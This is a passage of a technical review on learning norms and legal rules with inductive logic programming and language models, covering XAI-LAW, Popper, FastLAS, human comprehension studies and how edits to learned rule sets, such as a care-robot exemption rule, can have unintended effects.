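```
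must_repair(C) :- damage(C), caused(C), imputable(C),
                  unlawful(C), not excluded(C).

imputable(C) :- fault(C).
imputable(C) :- answerable_by_law(C).
imputable(C) :- answerable_by_common_opinion(C).

unlawful(C) :- breaks_unwritten_rule(C).
unlawful(C) :- breaks_statute(C), not justified(C).
unlawful(C) :- violates_right(C), not justified(C).

excluded(C) :- breaks_statute(C), not statute_protects(C).
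```

An act is imputable to a person if it was their fault or if they are answerable for its cause. The last rule covers statutes that were not meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The law has ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 possible cases, and the person must repair the damage in 112 of them.

Under this program, someone who violates another person's right without justification must repair the damage. But if the same act also breaks an unrelated statute, `excluded` holds and the duty disappears. This is probably not what the article means. Even when the law is written down, the "known" rationale in such a test is one person's formal reading of it.

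These results are again for neural networks. When Steging and colleagues trained them on 5,000 cases, enough to include practically every possible case, the networks were perfect or nearly perfect. With 500 training cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, they still scored 98% to 99% on a test set in which half the cases carried a duty to repair.

The networks' overall scores were no better than those of a program that ignored imputability altogether. Only 16 of the 1,024 cases meet every condition except imputability, so such a program would get just those 16 wrong. It would score 98.4% on the full set and about 99.1% on the balanced one.

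The dedicated test for imputability has 128 cases, including those 16, in which the law does not hold the person responsible for the damage. The networks scored 91% to 94% on the test, which means they wrongly imposed a duty to repair in roughly half to three quarters of the 16 cases. Steging and colleagues put this share at 87.5%, based on the networks' average output.

### Language models and Chinese judgments

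In the work described so far, somebody had already turned each case into a list of features. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Rule Induction*, instead gave language models the text of five to ten related judgments and asked for the rules behind them. Each rule had to state a condition, what a person may, must or must not do, and the legal consequence. It also had to apply to more than half of the judgments in the group.

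Fan and colleagues collected over nine million Chinese civil and criminal cases and grouped those that cited the same articles of law. They removed the citations from the texts so that the models could not look up the articles. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference rules for 5,121 groups, most of which served as training data. For the final test, three law graduate students wrote the rules for another 216 groups.

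The reference rules are either explicit rules from the statutes or implicit rules that describe courts' practice and appear in no statute. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each proposed rule matched a reference rule. Fan and colleagues checked its judgments about 114 rules and agreed with 97% of them.

| Model and method | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
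| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one prompt | 75% | 43% | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, repeated proposing and checking | 85% | 65% | 64.7 |
| Ministral-8B before training | 49% | 21% | 41.4 |
| Ministral-8B after training | 83% | 58% | 73.2 |

A small model trained on the data did better than much larger models that weren't trained on it. Some of that gain may come from learning how to phrase and select rules, because the students followed guidelines based on the prompts that had produced the training rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

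The lower scores on implicit rules are hard to interpret because the students also disagreed about them. Another lawyer might also have left out an implicit rule that a model misses. In a trial, Fan and colleagues compared the lists of rules that different students wrote for the same groups. They divided the number of rules on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.87 to 0.90 for explicit rules and 0.55 to 0.57 for implicit ones.

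The task also leaves out much of what makes norms hard to learn. Fan and colleagues exclude rules with exceptions, and the majority requirement removes conditions that matter in only a few judgments. Since the cases in a group all cite the same articles, they probably include few near misses.

### When nobody has written the conditions down

In a commentary on the 1993 paper, Verheij says it is important to ask whether a program can learn the rationale in a field like law from decided cases alone. Bench-Capon's experiments suggest that even if a program succeeded, its users could not confirm this from the cases. Networks with good and bad rationales scored nearly the same on test cases like their training cases. Bench-Capon concludes that people can assess a rationale only with independent knowledge of the field.

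For court decisions, that knowledge is in dispute. Lawyers call the principle on which a court decided a case the *ratio decidendi*, and Governatori and Stranieri describe identifying it as one of the most controversial issues in law. The reasons behind moral judgments are at least as difficult to identify. When the Andersons compared GenEth with five ethicists, they measured agreement on verdicts, but people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

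Real records might be more like the fail-one data than the fail-many data. Bench-Capon argues that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so refused claims would usually fail on one or two conditions, and only narrowly. That would help a learner, but the same behaviour could also make a condition impossible to learn from the records. If everyone knows that only spouses qualify, nobody else applies, so the records contain no claims refused for that reason. A program that learned from those records and then handled claims automatically would pay claimants even if they were not spouses.

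Near misses can serve as dedicated tests even when nobody can state the whole rule, since the learned rules should give the same verdicts on them as the experts do. This works only for conditions that somebody already suspects are relevant. Written reasons can suggest some of these conditions, although the reasons people give are not always the ones that led to their decisions.

People who use a learner on real decisions may also want different things from it. Možina and colleagues hope to find out whether officials follow the official rule in practice or a different one, perhaps with a systematic bias. Fan and colleagues mention that Chinese courts often give men harsher sentences than women for comparable offences, although no statute requires this. They count such patterns as implicit rules. A learner that found this pattern would have succeeded for an auditor, but a court that used the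 learned rule as guidance would go on giving men harsher sentences.

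## What limits the size of the rule sets that can be learned?

Most of the norms that researchers have learned with ILP have two or three conditions. Bench-Capon's invented benefit has six, and a real statute can have many more. Learned norms are small partly because the number of possible rules grows very quickly with each added condition, and partly because people have to turn the cases into facts.

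### How fast the search grows

Suppose a hospital records 20 yes-or-no properties of each patient. A rule can use each property or its negation, so there are 40 possible conditions. These are the possible rule bodies with up to four conditions:

| Conditions in the body | Possible bodies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 780 |
| 3 | 9,880 |
| 4 | 91,390 |
| Total | 102,090 |

Of the 102,090 possible rule bodies, 87,440 do not contradict themselves. A policy with three rules can use any three of the 102,090 bodies, which gives about 1.8 × 10^14 policies. A computer that checked a million policies a second would need more than five years to check them all.

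A single rule that grants the welfare benefit would need at least six conditions. Raising the limit from four conditions to six increases the number of possible rule bodies to about 4.6 million, 45 times as many.

Those rules concern one patient at a time. Many norms relate several people or things, so they need more variables. If each of the 20 predicates took two arguments and a rule could use four variables, there would be 640 possible conditions and about 7 billion bodies. Even a small vocabulary can allow many rules. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) gives an example with eight predicates about lists and numbers, where there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules with at most four literals and four variables each.

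D'Asaro measured the cost of extra variables in FastLAS, on a task whose answer needs only two:

| Variables allowed | Candidate rules kept | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 0.09 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 seconds |
| 5 | unknown | stopped after 2 minutes |

Every run that finished returned the same rule. D'Asaro also allowed the condition that two things are different, which made learning with four variables take four times as long. Norms sometimes need that condition, for example when two different people must sign.

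Much of this computation comes from grounding, the step that replaces variables with constants. If a library has 500 members and 2,000 books, a rule about one member and one book has a million instances. A rule that also compares the day of a loan with the day of a return could have 133 billion instances over a year. Solvers skip instances whose facts never occur, so the real number is far smaller, but it still grows with the length of the trace. Representing the duty to return a book as a fluent helps, because each rule then only has to connect one day with the next.

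### What XAI-LAW learned from judgments

Dovier and colleagues ran ILASP on groups of articles from the Italian Criminal Code. They encoded about 22 judgments for each group and 70 for the largest. For some groups they wrote the candidate rules by hand, and for others they used mode declarations to generate them:

| Articles | Candidate rules | Source of the candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and robbery (3 articles) | 11 | by hand | 0.20 seconds |
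| Beatings and personal injury (2) | 21 | by hand | 0.24 seconds |
| Beatings and personal injury (2) | 93,996 | generated | 549.6 seconds |
| Crimes against the person (11) | 531 | by hand | 3.0 seconds |
| Aggravated injury (1) | 5,418 | generated | 6.1 seconds |

In the longest run, ILASP spent 204 seconds listing the candidates, 292 seconds working out what each failed hypothesis ruled out, and only 52 seconds searching for hypotheses.

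Generating the candidates for theft and robbery, and for the group of 11 articles, would have taken more than the computer's 16 GB of memory. Dovier and colleagues blame the number of predicates, since laws are very specific and each one brings in new terms. The number of articles was not the main problem, because theft and robbery account for only three.

One of the learned rules is about slapping:

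```
damage(R, V) :- R != V, agent(R), agent(V), slap(R, V).
```

Under one rule, an offender R damages a victim V if R slaps V and they are different people. Dovier and colleagues also use this rule to show how a person can write a candidate by hand, based on an earlier judgment. If a person had already listed the rule, ILASP only had to select it, because that person had read the judgment, decided that the slap was the relevant fact and written a general rule.

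Selecting from handwritten rules can still be useful, because ILASP may reject a rule that a lawyer expected to need or show that two rules can replace five. But with only 21 candidates, it can't return a rule that nobody thought of. The run with 93,996 candidates left more to discover, though people still chose the predicates. Dovier and colleagues report how long each run took but not how accurate the learned rules are on new judgments, so their experiment doesn't show whether the wider search found better rules. One simple test would be to add plausible but wrong rules to the handwritten list and check whether 22 judgments are enough for ILASP to reject them.

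### Avoiding the full list

FastLAS never builds the full list of candidate rules. D'Asaro shows that in a small task about birds, ILASP lists ten candidates while FastLAS keeps one. This limits FastLAS to learning fewer kinds of rule than ILASP.

FastLAS can learn many rules if each one is simple. D'Asaro's access-control log had 449 requests with 13 attributes, and FastLAS took about 20 seconds to learn the policy of about 55 rules. On the CAVIAR videos, it learned 13 rules about when meetings start and end. A policy with dozens of short, independent rules can therefore be easier to learn than one rule that connects five people or things.

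Popper avoids the full list in another way. It proposes one hypothesis at a time, starting with the smallest, and tests it in Prolog. Each failure then rules out other hypotheses:

- If a rule permits none of the loans it should permit, adding conditions cannot help, so Popper discards every longer version of the rule.
- If a rule permits a loan it should refuse, removing conditions cannot help, so Popper discards every more general version.

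In the hospital example, rejecting one single-condition rule for the first reason removes 9,920 of the 102,090 rule bodies. Popper also saves rules that cover some positive examples and no negative ones, then looks for the smallest combination of them that covers all the positive examples.

This pruning relies on longer rules having narrower effects, which isn't always true when a hypothesis defines its own exceptions. Suppose the robot must notify the doctor unless a patient is exempt. Adding a condition to the rule for `exempt` makes fewer patients exempt, so the robot must notify the doctor about more patients. The basic version of Popper learns only rules without `not`. A designer can supply a predicate such as `not_reference` as a fact, but the basic version still can't learn a new exception as a separate rule. Cerna and Cropper published a method for learning with negation in 2024,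 but not all of the newest speed improvements work with it.

### Two recent additions to Popper

One improvement removes rules that differ only in the names of their variables, such as these two:

```
suspended(P) :- borrows(P, X), stored_in(X, Y), closed(Y).
suspended(P) :- borrows(P, Y), stored_in(Y, X), closed(X).
```

A rule with eight variables besides the one in its head can be written in up to 40,320 ways that differ only in how those variables are named. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) adds constraints that remove many of these duplicates and always keep at least one version of the rule. Removing every duplicate would be at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem for which no fast general method is known.

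The other improvement is a program called Shrinker, which Cropper and colleagues present in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space*. It analyses the background knowledge for a few seconds before learning starts and excludes unnecessary rules from Popper's search. Some of these rules can never apply, such as one that requires a book to be both lost and on the shelf when no book in the records is both. Others have a condition they don't need. For example, a rule that requires something to be a reference book doesn't also need to require that it is a book, if every reference book is one.

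The largest savings were dramatic:

| Addition | Task | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry breaking | Classify toy trains, 7 variables | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Symmetry breaking | Same, 8 variables | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Symmetry breaking | Same, 9 variables | stopped after an hour | 17 seconds |
| Shrinker | Learn the scoring of rock, paper, scissors | 353 seconds | 51 seconds |
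| Shrinker | Learn when a game of Horseshoe ends | 10 hours | 33 seconds |

The times for symmetry breaking cover only generating hypotheses, while those for Shrinker cover the whole learning process. Most tasks gained less. Symmetry breaking shortened total learning time on 128 of 449 tasks and lengthened it on 12. Shrinker shortened it on 178 of 419 tasks and lengthened it on 18.

These results are encouraging for norms because learning a game's rules from records of play resembles learning an institution's rules from traces. But Cropper and colleagues' proof that Shrinker is safe covers only programs without negation as failure, and they don't know how to extend all their results to programs that use it, so the guarantee doesn't cover rules learned together with their exceptions. Shrinker also assumes that anything missing from the records is false. If a later case breaks a pattern, such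 as the first lost book to turn up on the shelf, the designer has to run Shrinker again.

### Smaller tasks and weaker guarantees

Splitting a domain makes the search much smaller. If the hospital could divide its 20 properties into two unrelated groups of ten, each group would have 6,195 bodies, for a total of 12,390 instead of 102,090. But no rule could then combine properties from both groups.

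For XAI-LAW, Dovier and colleagues learned two groups of articles separately, even though both involve violence to the person, which separates robbery from snatch theft in one group and is part of the crimes of beating and personal injury in the other. They used one predicate for each concept throughout the code and added learned rules to the background knowledge, so ILASP can use what it learned from one group when learning another. It could still miss a rule that depends on judgments from both groups.

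Incremental learning saves work when judgments arrive over several years. But it doesn't make a difficult case easier to analyse, and the old verdicts stay in force unless someone removes them. D'Asaro warns that if the user leaves the mode declarations out of a new batch, FastLAS ignores the new cases without reporting an error.

Learning can also be faster if the hypothesis doesn't have to be the shortest one. On one tiny task in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, ILASP took 1.56 seconds to find the shortest solution, while a newer algorithm took 0.005 seconds to find a solution with one extra condition. An extra condition in a norm may be harmless or may deny someone a right, so a person would need to check it.

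### Can language models replace the search?

Benterki and colleagues replaced Popper's generator with language models, which needed few attempts but were slower overall. Popper averaged 82 seconds per task, compared with 334 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 398 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,632 for GPT 5.4 Pro. The models needed much less guidance than Popper and received no limits on the number of variables or the length of a rule. On one picture puzzle, Popper took almost 20 minutes and ten refinements, while the models needed one or two attempts.

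Unlike Popper, the language models are not complete learners. A later version of a model may return a different rule from the same cases, which would be a problem for an authority that has to justify its policy. The evidence comes from small tasks, whose solutions averaged fewer than three rules. The first prompt contains all the background knowledge and every example. Benterki and colleagues leave larger tasks to future work.

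Their tasks also came from Popper's own benchmark. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), which combines language models with symbolic search, uses a harder benchmark. Each of its 300 tasks describes several small worlds completely, and the system must find a formula that picks out the right objects. The benchmark leaves out the simplest tasks that eight systems had solved consistently and includes some that none of them had solved. Perfect scores on the older benchmark therefore don't mean that learning rules has become easy in general.

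Conventional search is still practical when the vocabulary is small. In *CRAFT* (2026), a study of robots that adapt to new situations, Popper averaged one second per learning call over 29,045 calls. A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote rules that were mostly too narrow, and it scored 0.235 below one of the study's own methods in new situations. In a separate test, Popper scored 0.075 below the same method. The language model's result is weak evidence about the most capable models because it is small.

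*CRAFT* also reports that Popper's choice among equally good programs depends on Python's hash seed, which is unrelated to the task. FastLAS can likewise return different rules of equal cost from one run to the next. A designer who runs a learner only once may therefore adopt a norm that another run on the same cases would not have produced. Repeating the run with different seeds is an easy way to find such ties.

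### The work of writing the facts

Dovier and colleagues warn that encoding cases by hand can become a bottleneck. Faster search does not reduce this work. The five runs of XAI-LAW covered 17 articles and about 136 judgments, or eight per article. People had to read each judgment, choose the predicates and write the facts. At the same rate, 100 articles would need about 800 judgments.

Encoding cases takes legal judgement as well as time. In one Italian case, a man held a woman's head still and took her earrings. The difference between robbery and snatch theft can depend on how closely an object adheres to the victim's body, but the legal code doesn't define how to measure this. Dovier and colleagues entered an adherence of 4 because earrings lock to the earlobes. The learner treats that number as a fact, although a defence lawyer might dispute it.

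Different judgments can also use different words for the same concept. If one encoder writes `hit` and another writes `strike`, the learner treats them as unrelated unless a rule connects them. In *XAI-LAW Towards a logic programming tool for taking and explaining legal decisions*, Dovier, Dreossi and Formisano had already identified translating technical judgments into facts as the issue to solve before the system could update itself from new cases.

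Ordinary software can do much of the encoding when the source material is regular. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, built an automatic pipeline for weather forecasts in north-eastern Italy. It recognises the icons at nine places on a forecast map and turns them into facts about cloud and rain. It also extracts facts about wind, temperature and humidity from hourly data at six heights. People still had to design these features, and experts advised that large fronts of humidity and temperature matter more than small patches. Once the features exist, each new day needs almost no manual work. Judgments are harder to encode this way because they have no fixed set of symbols like the map's icons.

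Language models are the obvious candidates for translating text, but there is little evidence on how well they do it for norms. Yang and colleagues had a language model translate descriptions into facts, but they had generated the descriptions from templates. Dovier and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a harder problem and asked it to encode the legal idea of adherence to the body. It produced these rules:

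```
tight_adherence(P, X) :- establishes_control(P, X).
establishes_control(P, X) :- physical_adherence(P, X).
```

The rules conflate the thief's control of an object with how it is attached to the victim. They also treat every physical adherence as tight, which removes the distinction the court needs. This is one failure by an unspecified version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what current models can do. Neither study measured how accurately a model turns real judgments into facts, or how much time it saves a lawyer who has to check the result.

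Accuracy would have to be very high before checking became unnecessary. If each judgment needs 20 facts and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, about a third of the judgments would contain at least one mistake, or roughly seven in a group of 22. At 99.5% accuracy, about two of the 22 would. With so few cases, one wrong fact can add or remove a condition in the learned rule.

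A project could reduce the checking by having two different models encode each judgment and sending only their disagreements to a lawyer. This would catch many careless errors but not a misreading that both models make, such as the one about adherence. The lawyer would still need to check a random sample of the judgments on which the models agree.

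## Can people read the learned rules and correct them?

Someone who has checked the facts of each case still has to check the rules that the program learned from them. ILP is supposed to make this easy. Dyoub and colleagues, for example, argue that learned hypotheses "are logic programs, so they are comprehensible by humans". This runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- The program can print the rule.
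- People who read the rule can work out what it implies for a new case.
- People who change the rule get the effect they intended and no others.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) guarantees that the learned rules are in symbolic form, but not that people can understand or correct them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a scale that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 to distinguish three kinds of learner. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data, and a strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner can also teach it to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. The scale doesn't cover whether people can correct the rules.

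### What people learn from a learned program

Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018. They invented a chemistry problem whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent" and tested 43 students who knew Prolog. One group of 22 studied examples and tried to find the rule, but only one student succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they read the rules that an ILP system had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.2. A second group read the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.3. The two groups' scores after reading did not differ significantly, so practice probably doesn't explain the improvement.

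The rules clearly helped, but students with a background in logic still got between a quarter and two fifths of the answers wrong. The program had only four short rules and no exceptions. In a separate experiment with 78 students, programs were easier to understand when they used familiar names such as `mother` instead of `q2`. Only 32 of the students could say what a recursive program for "ancestor" meant.

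*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations can also make people perform worse. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that people would not recognise it. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 with middling initial scores. Half of them received explanations during training, and the other half saw only the correct moves.

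| Position | The learned rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | make the winning move | no clear difference |
| Win in two moves | create two threats and leave the opponent none | better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | seven linked rules, which include the two-move rule | worse play (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to take in and applying it is easier than working out the answer unaided. The evidence for this is limited. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and a trial of the island game with students compared a group of seven with a group of two. People who could use a rule could not necessarily state it. For two-move positions, only 2 of 37 written answers from online participants who had seen explanations described the strategy well, compared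 with 1 of 33 from those who had not.

The order of teaching matters too. Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood some pairs of concepts better when taught in one order than in the other. This suggests trying different orders when explaining a learned norm, such as explaining what "exempt" means before showing the rules that depend on it.

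Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models to write the explanations. They analysed results from 144 people, who had to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit. Neither the language models' explanations nor short ones by experts had a significant overall effect. Among the 56 people who started well, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits and the language models' did not, but this comparison was exploratory. Language models acting as judges had preferred the longer, machine-written explanations to the templates from earlier studies. Newer models may write better explanations, but their developers should test those explanations on people rather than rely on another model's rating.

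None of these tasks involved norms. With norms, people already have opinions about the right answer, so a nurse might predict a robot's verdict correctly without understanding its rules. A fair test would need cases where the rules lead to a different verdict from the nurse's own.

### Why reading one rule at a time can mislead

In a program with exceptions, a new rule can cancel the effects of an old one without changing its text. Suppose a hospital's care robot has the first three of these rules (type conditions omitted), and the designer adds the fourth:

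```
1: notify(P) :- high_harm(P), not exempt(P).
2: exempt(P) :- signed_refusal(P), not outdated(P).
3: urge(P) :- medicine_due(P), not exempt(P).

4: outdated(P) :- signed_years_ago(P).
```

Under rule 1, the robot notifies the doctor about a patient who faces serious harm, unless the patient is exempt. Under rule 3, it urges patients to take medicine that is due, with the same exemption. A signed refusal makes a patient exempt. The designer worries that some refusals are very old and wants the doctor to check whether they still apply, so rule 4 adds an exception to the exemption.

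Hugo signed his refusal six years ago. He faces serious harm, and his medicine is due:

| | Is Hugo exempt? | Notify the doctor? | Urge him to take the medicine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rule 4 | yes | no | no |
| After rule 4 | no | yes | yes |

The robot now notifies the doctor about Hugo, as the designer intended. But it also urges Hugo to take a medicine he refused in writing, before anyone has checked whether he has changed his mind. Rule 4 mentions neither notifying nor urging, and the text of rule 3 hasn't changed. The designer would have had to look up every rule that uses `exempt` to foresee the problem.

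A safer change is to leave out rule 4 and add a second reason for notifying the doctor:

```
notify(P) :- high_harm(P), signed_years_ago(P).
```

Hugo then stays exempt from being urged. The two corrections are about equally long and have the same effect on notification, so a designer who tested only notification would see no difference between them.

### From a verdict to its rule, and from the rule to its cases

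A person who disagrees with a verdict needs to find the rule behind it and then the cases behind the rule. GenEth displays a graph that links each training case to the part of the principle it satisfies. The fourth disjunct of the driving principle covers Case 5, the speeding driver, but its condition about harm is there to exclude Case 3, the drive to hospital. An engineer who followed the link to Case 5 might delete the condition as unnecessary, and the principle would then also favour taking control from the driver in Case 3.

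A program could find these hidden reasons by deleting each condition in turn and listing the training verdicts that become wrong. The links also need checking. Anderson and Anderson assign Case 1 to the fourth disjunct and Case 5 to the fifth in their description of the graph, but the two cases are swapped in the principle as printed.

Explanation tools for answer set programs can trace a verdict to its rules. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) introduced xclingo, which lets programmers attach a sentence to each rule. xclingo then prints the sentences for the rules that contributed to a verdict as a tree of reasons. Dovier and colleagues used it for their encoding of the Italian Criminal Code. In one example, the top line is that Carlo evidently injured Beatrice, and the lines below give the reasons: he caused her a skin lesion and intended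 to harm her. Dovier and colleagues also tried xASP, which draws the reasoning as a graph of facts and rules. Over 30 test cases each, xclingo took an average of 0.078 seconds and xASP took 1.65 seconds, so both are fast enough to use.

xclingo's explanations use sentences written by a person, so they are only as reliable as that person's wording. In Carlo's case, the sentence begins "It is evident that", and xclingo would print those words even if the defence strongly disputed the facts. If someone edits a rule but forgets to update its sentence, the explanation will describe the old rule.

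The tools also differ in how they treat exceptions. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) compares them on a program in which an owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician. xclingo explains a sale by listing only that the animal is a donkey and that it is old. xASP2, the newer version of xASP, also shows the assumption that the donkey is not a musician. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) proves that xclingo 2.0 produces exactly the explanations its definition allows, but this definition links a verdict only to conditions without `not`.

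For Hugo, xclingo would therefore explain the call to the doctor by the serious harm alone. A nurse who knew about his refusal might think that the robot had ignored it. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) presents xASP2, which is designed to explain false atoms as well as true ones. Its graph would add that Hugo is not exempt. Under the paper's definitions, however, the graph for a simple program like this one would not show why, because `exempt(hugo)` is already false before the explanation starts. The nurse would still have to read rules 2 and 4 to learn that the refusal counts as outdated.

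XAI-LAW adds the atom `using_judgment` to the answer set whenever a rule learned from past judgments applies. The atom doesn't identify the judgment, and it appears even if the articles of the code alone would give the same verdict. A lawyer could check whether the learned rules changed the verdict by running the case again without them.

### Three ways to correct a rule set

Once people have found a mistake, they can edit the rule, add a case and run the learner again, or change the background knowledge.

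| Correction | Main advantage | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the rule | The designer controls the wording | Verdicts under other rules that use the same predicate; the next round of learning may also undo the edit |
| Add a case and relearn | The new rules fit the new verdict, if the learner must fit every case | Verdicts on cases that nobody has judged |
| Change the background knowledge | Every rule uses the corrected fact or definition | Verdicts under learned rules that relied on the old one |

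Rule 4 shows that an edit can have side effects, and GenEth's second driving case shows that relearning can too. Taking control was better for lane-keeping by 2 in that case, so GenEth added the disjunct `lane >= 1`. This also changed how the principle ranks the actions when taking control is worse for autonomy but better for lane-keeping by only 1. It used to favour leaving the driver in control, and it now ranks each action above the other. The ethicist had not judged any such case.

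A correction to the background knowledge is easy to get wrong because the learned rules stay the same. In XAI-LAW, how tightly an object adheres to the victim's body helps to separate robbery from snatch theft. When the level is uncertain, a choice rule produces one answer set for each level, and new evidence can then eliminate some of them. Dovier and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, and they add a constraint that discards levels below 2. But in their case about earrings, level 4 means a tight fit, so a visible gap ought to discard the high levels instead. The printed comparison seems to be reversed, and it would keep the levels that point towards robbery. Readability gives little protection against this kind of mistake, since the constraint is only one line long and easy to read.

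### Rerunning old cases

The usual safeguard is to rerun every old case after each correction, as Corapi and colleagues do with their use cases. Dovier and colleagues do something similar when they refine their encoding of the articles, adding the facts of a known criminal case to the program one at a time. If the program then has no answer set, the rules are too strict, and the team looks for a missing exception. If it has an answer set, they check that the result is as expected, since a wrong result suggests the rules are too weak. They can then leave out some facts to see whether the outcome changes, which may reveal further exceptions.

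Rerunning the old cases checks only the verdicts that somebody recorded. If the hospital's cases show when the robot should notify the doctor but not when it should urge a patient, rule 4 will pass. Each stored case should therefore include all the robot's decisions, not only the one that prompted the case. Someone must also review the failures, because the hospital may now want to reverse an old verdict.

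A designer could check more thoroughly by comparing the rules before and after the change on cases that nobody has judged. In Hugo's example, a patient may or may not face serious harm, may or may not have medicine due, and may have no refusal, a recent one or an old one. That makes 12 kinds of patient. Rule 4 changes the decisions for three of them, and in two of those the robot starts urging people it used to leave alone. A designer could read this list in a minute. If the vocabulary were larger, a solver could search for differences and show a few examples of each type.

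### Who has corrected learned norms so far?

In the main published examples, the people who inspected the rules had usually helped build the system. Corapi and colleagues corrected a bad repair of their file-sharing institution after looking at the violations it produced. This shows the process can work, but they had written the institution themselves and knew what the rules should be. In the experiment by Možina and colleagues, an expert improved the rules for a welfare benefit by explaining individual decisions, but the right conditions were again already known.

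To evaluate GenEth, four ethicists from outside the project chose between actions in test cases, but Anderson and Anderson did not ask them to read the principle, find a fault in it or repair it. Dovier and colleagues consulted legal experts while encoding the articles and intend their system to support judges, but they report no test in which judges or lawyers used the explanations.

This evidence suggests that specialists can correct small rule sets when they already know the answer. Researchers could easily test whether a nurse or a judge could do so too. They could give nurses the first three rules of Hugo's example and ask for a change that brings old refusals to the doctor's attention and does nothing else. Comparing each nurse's version with the original on the 12 kinds of patient would show whether the correction worked and what else it changed. The researchers could also give half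 of the nurses an explanation tool to see whether it leads to fewer unintended changes.
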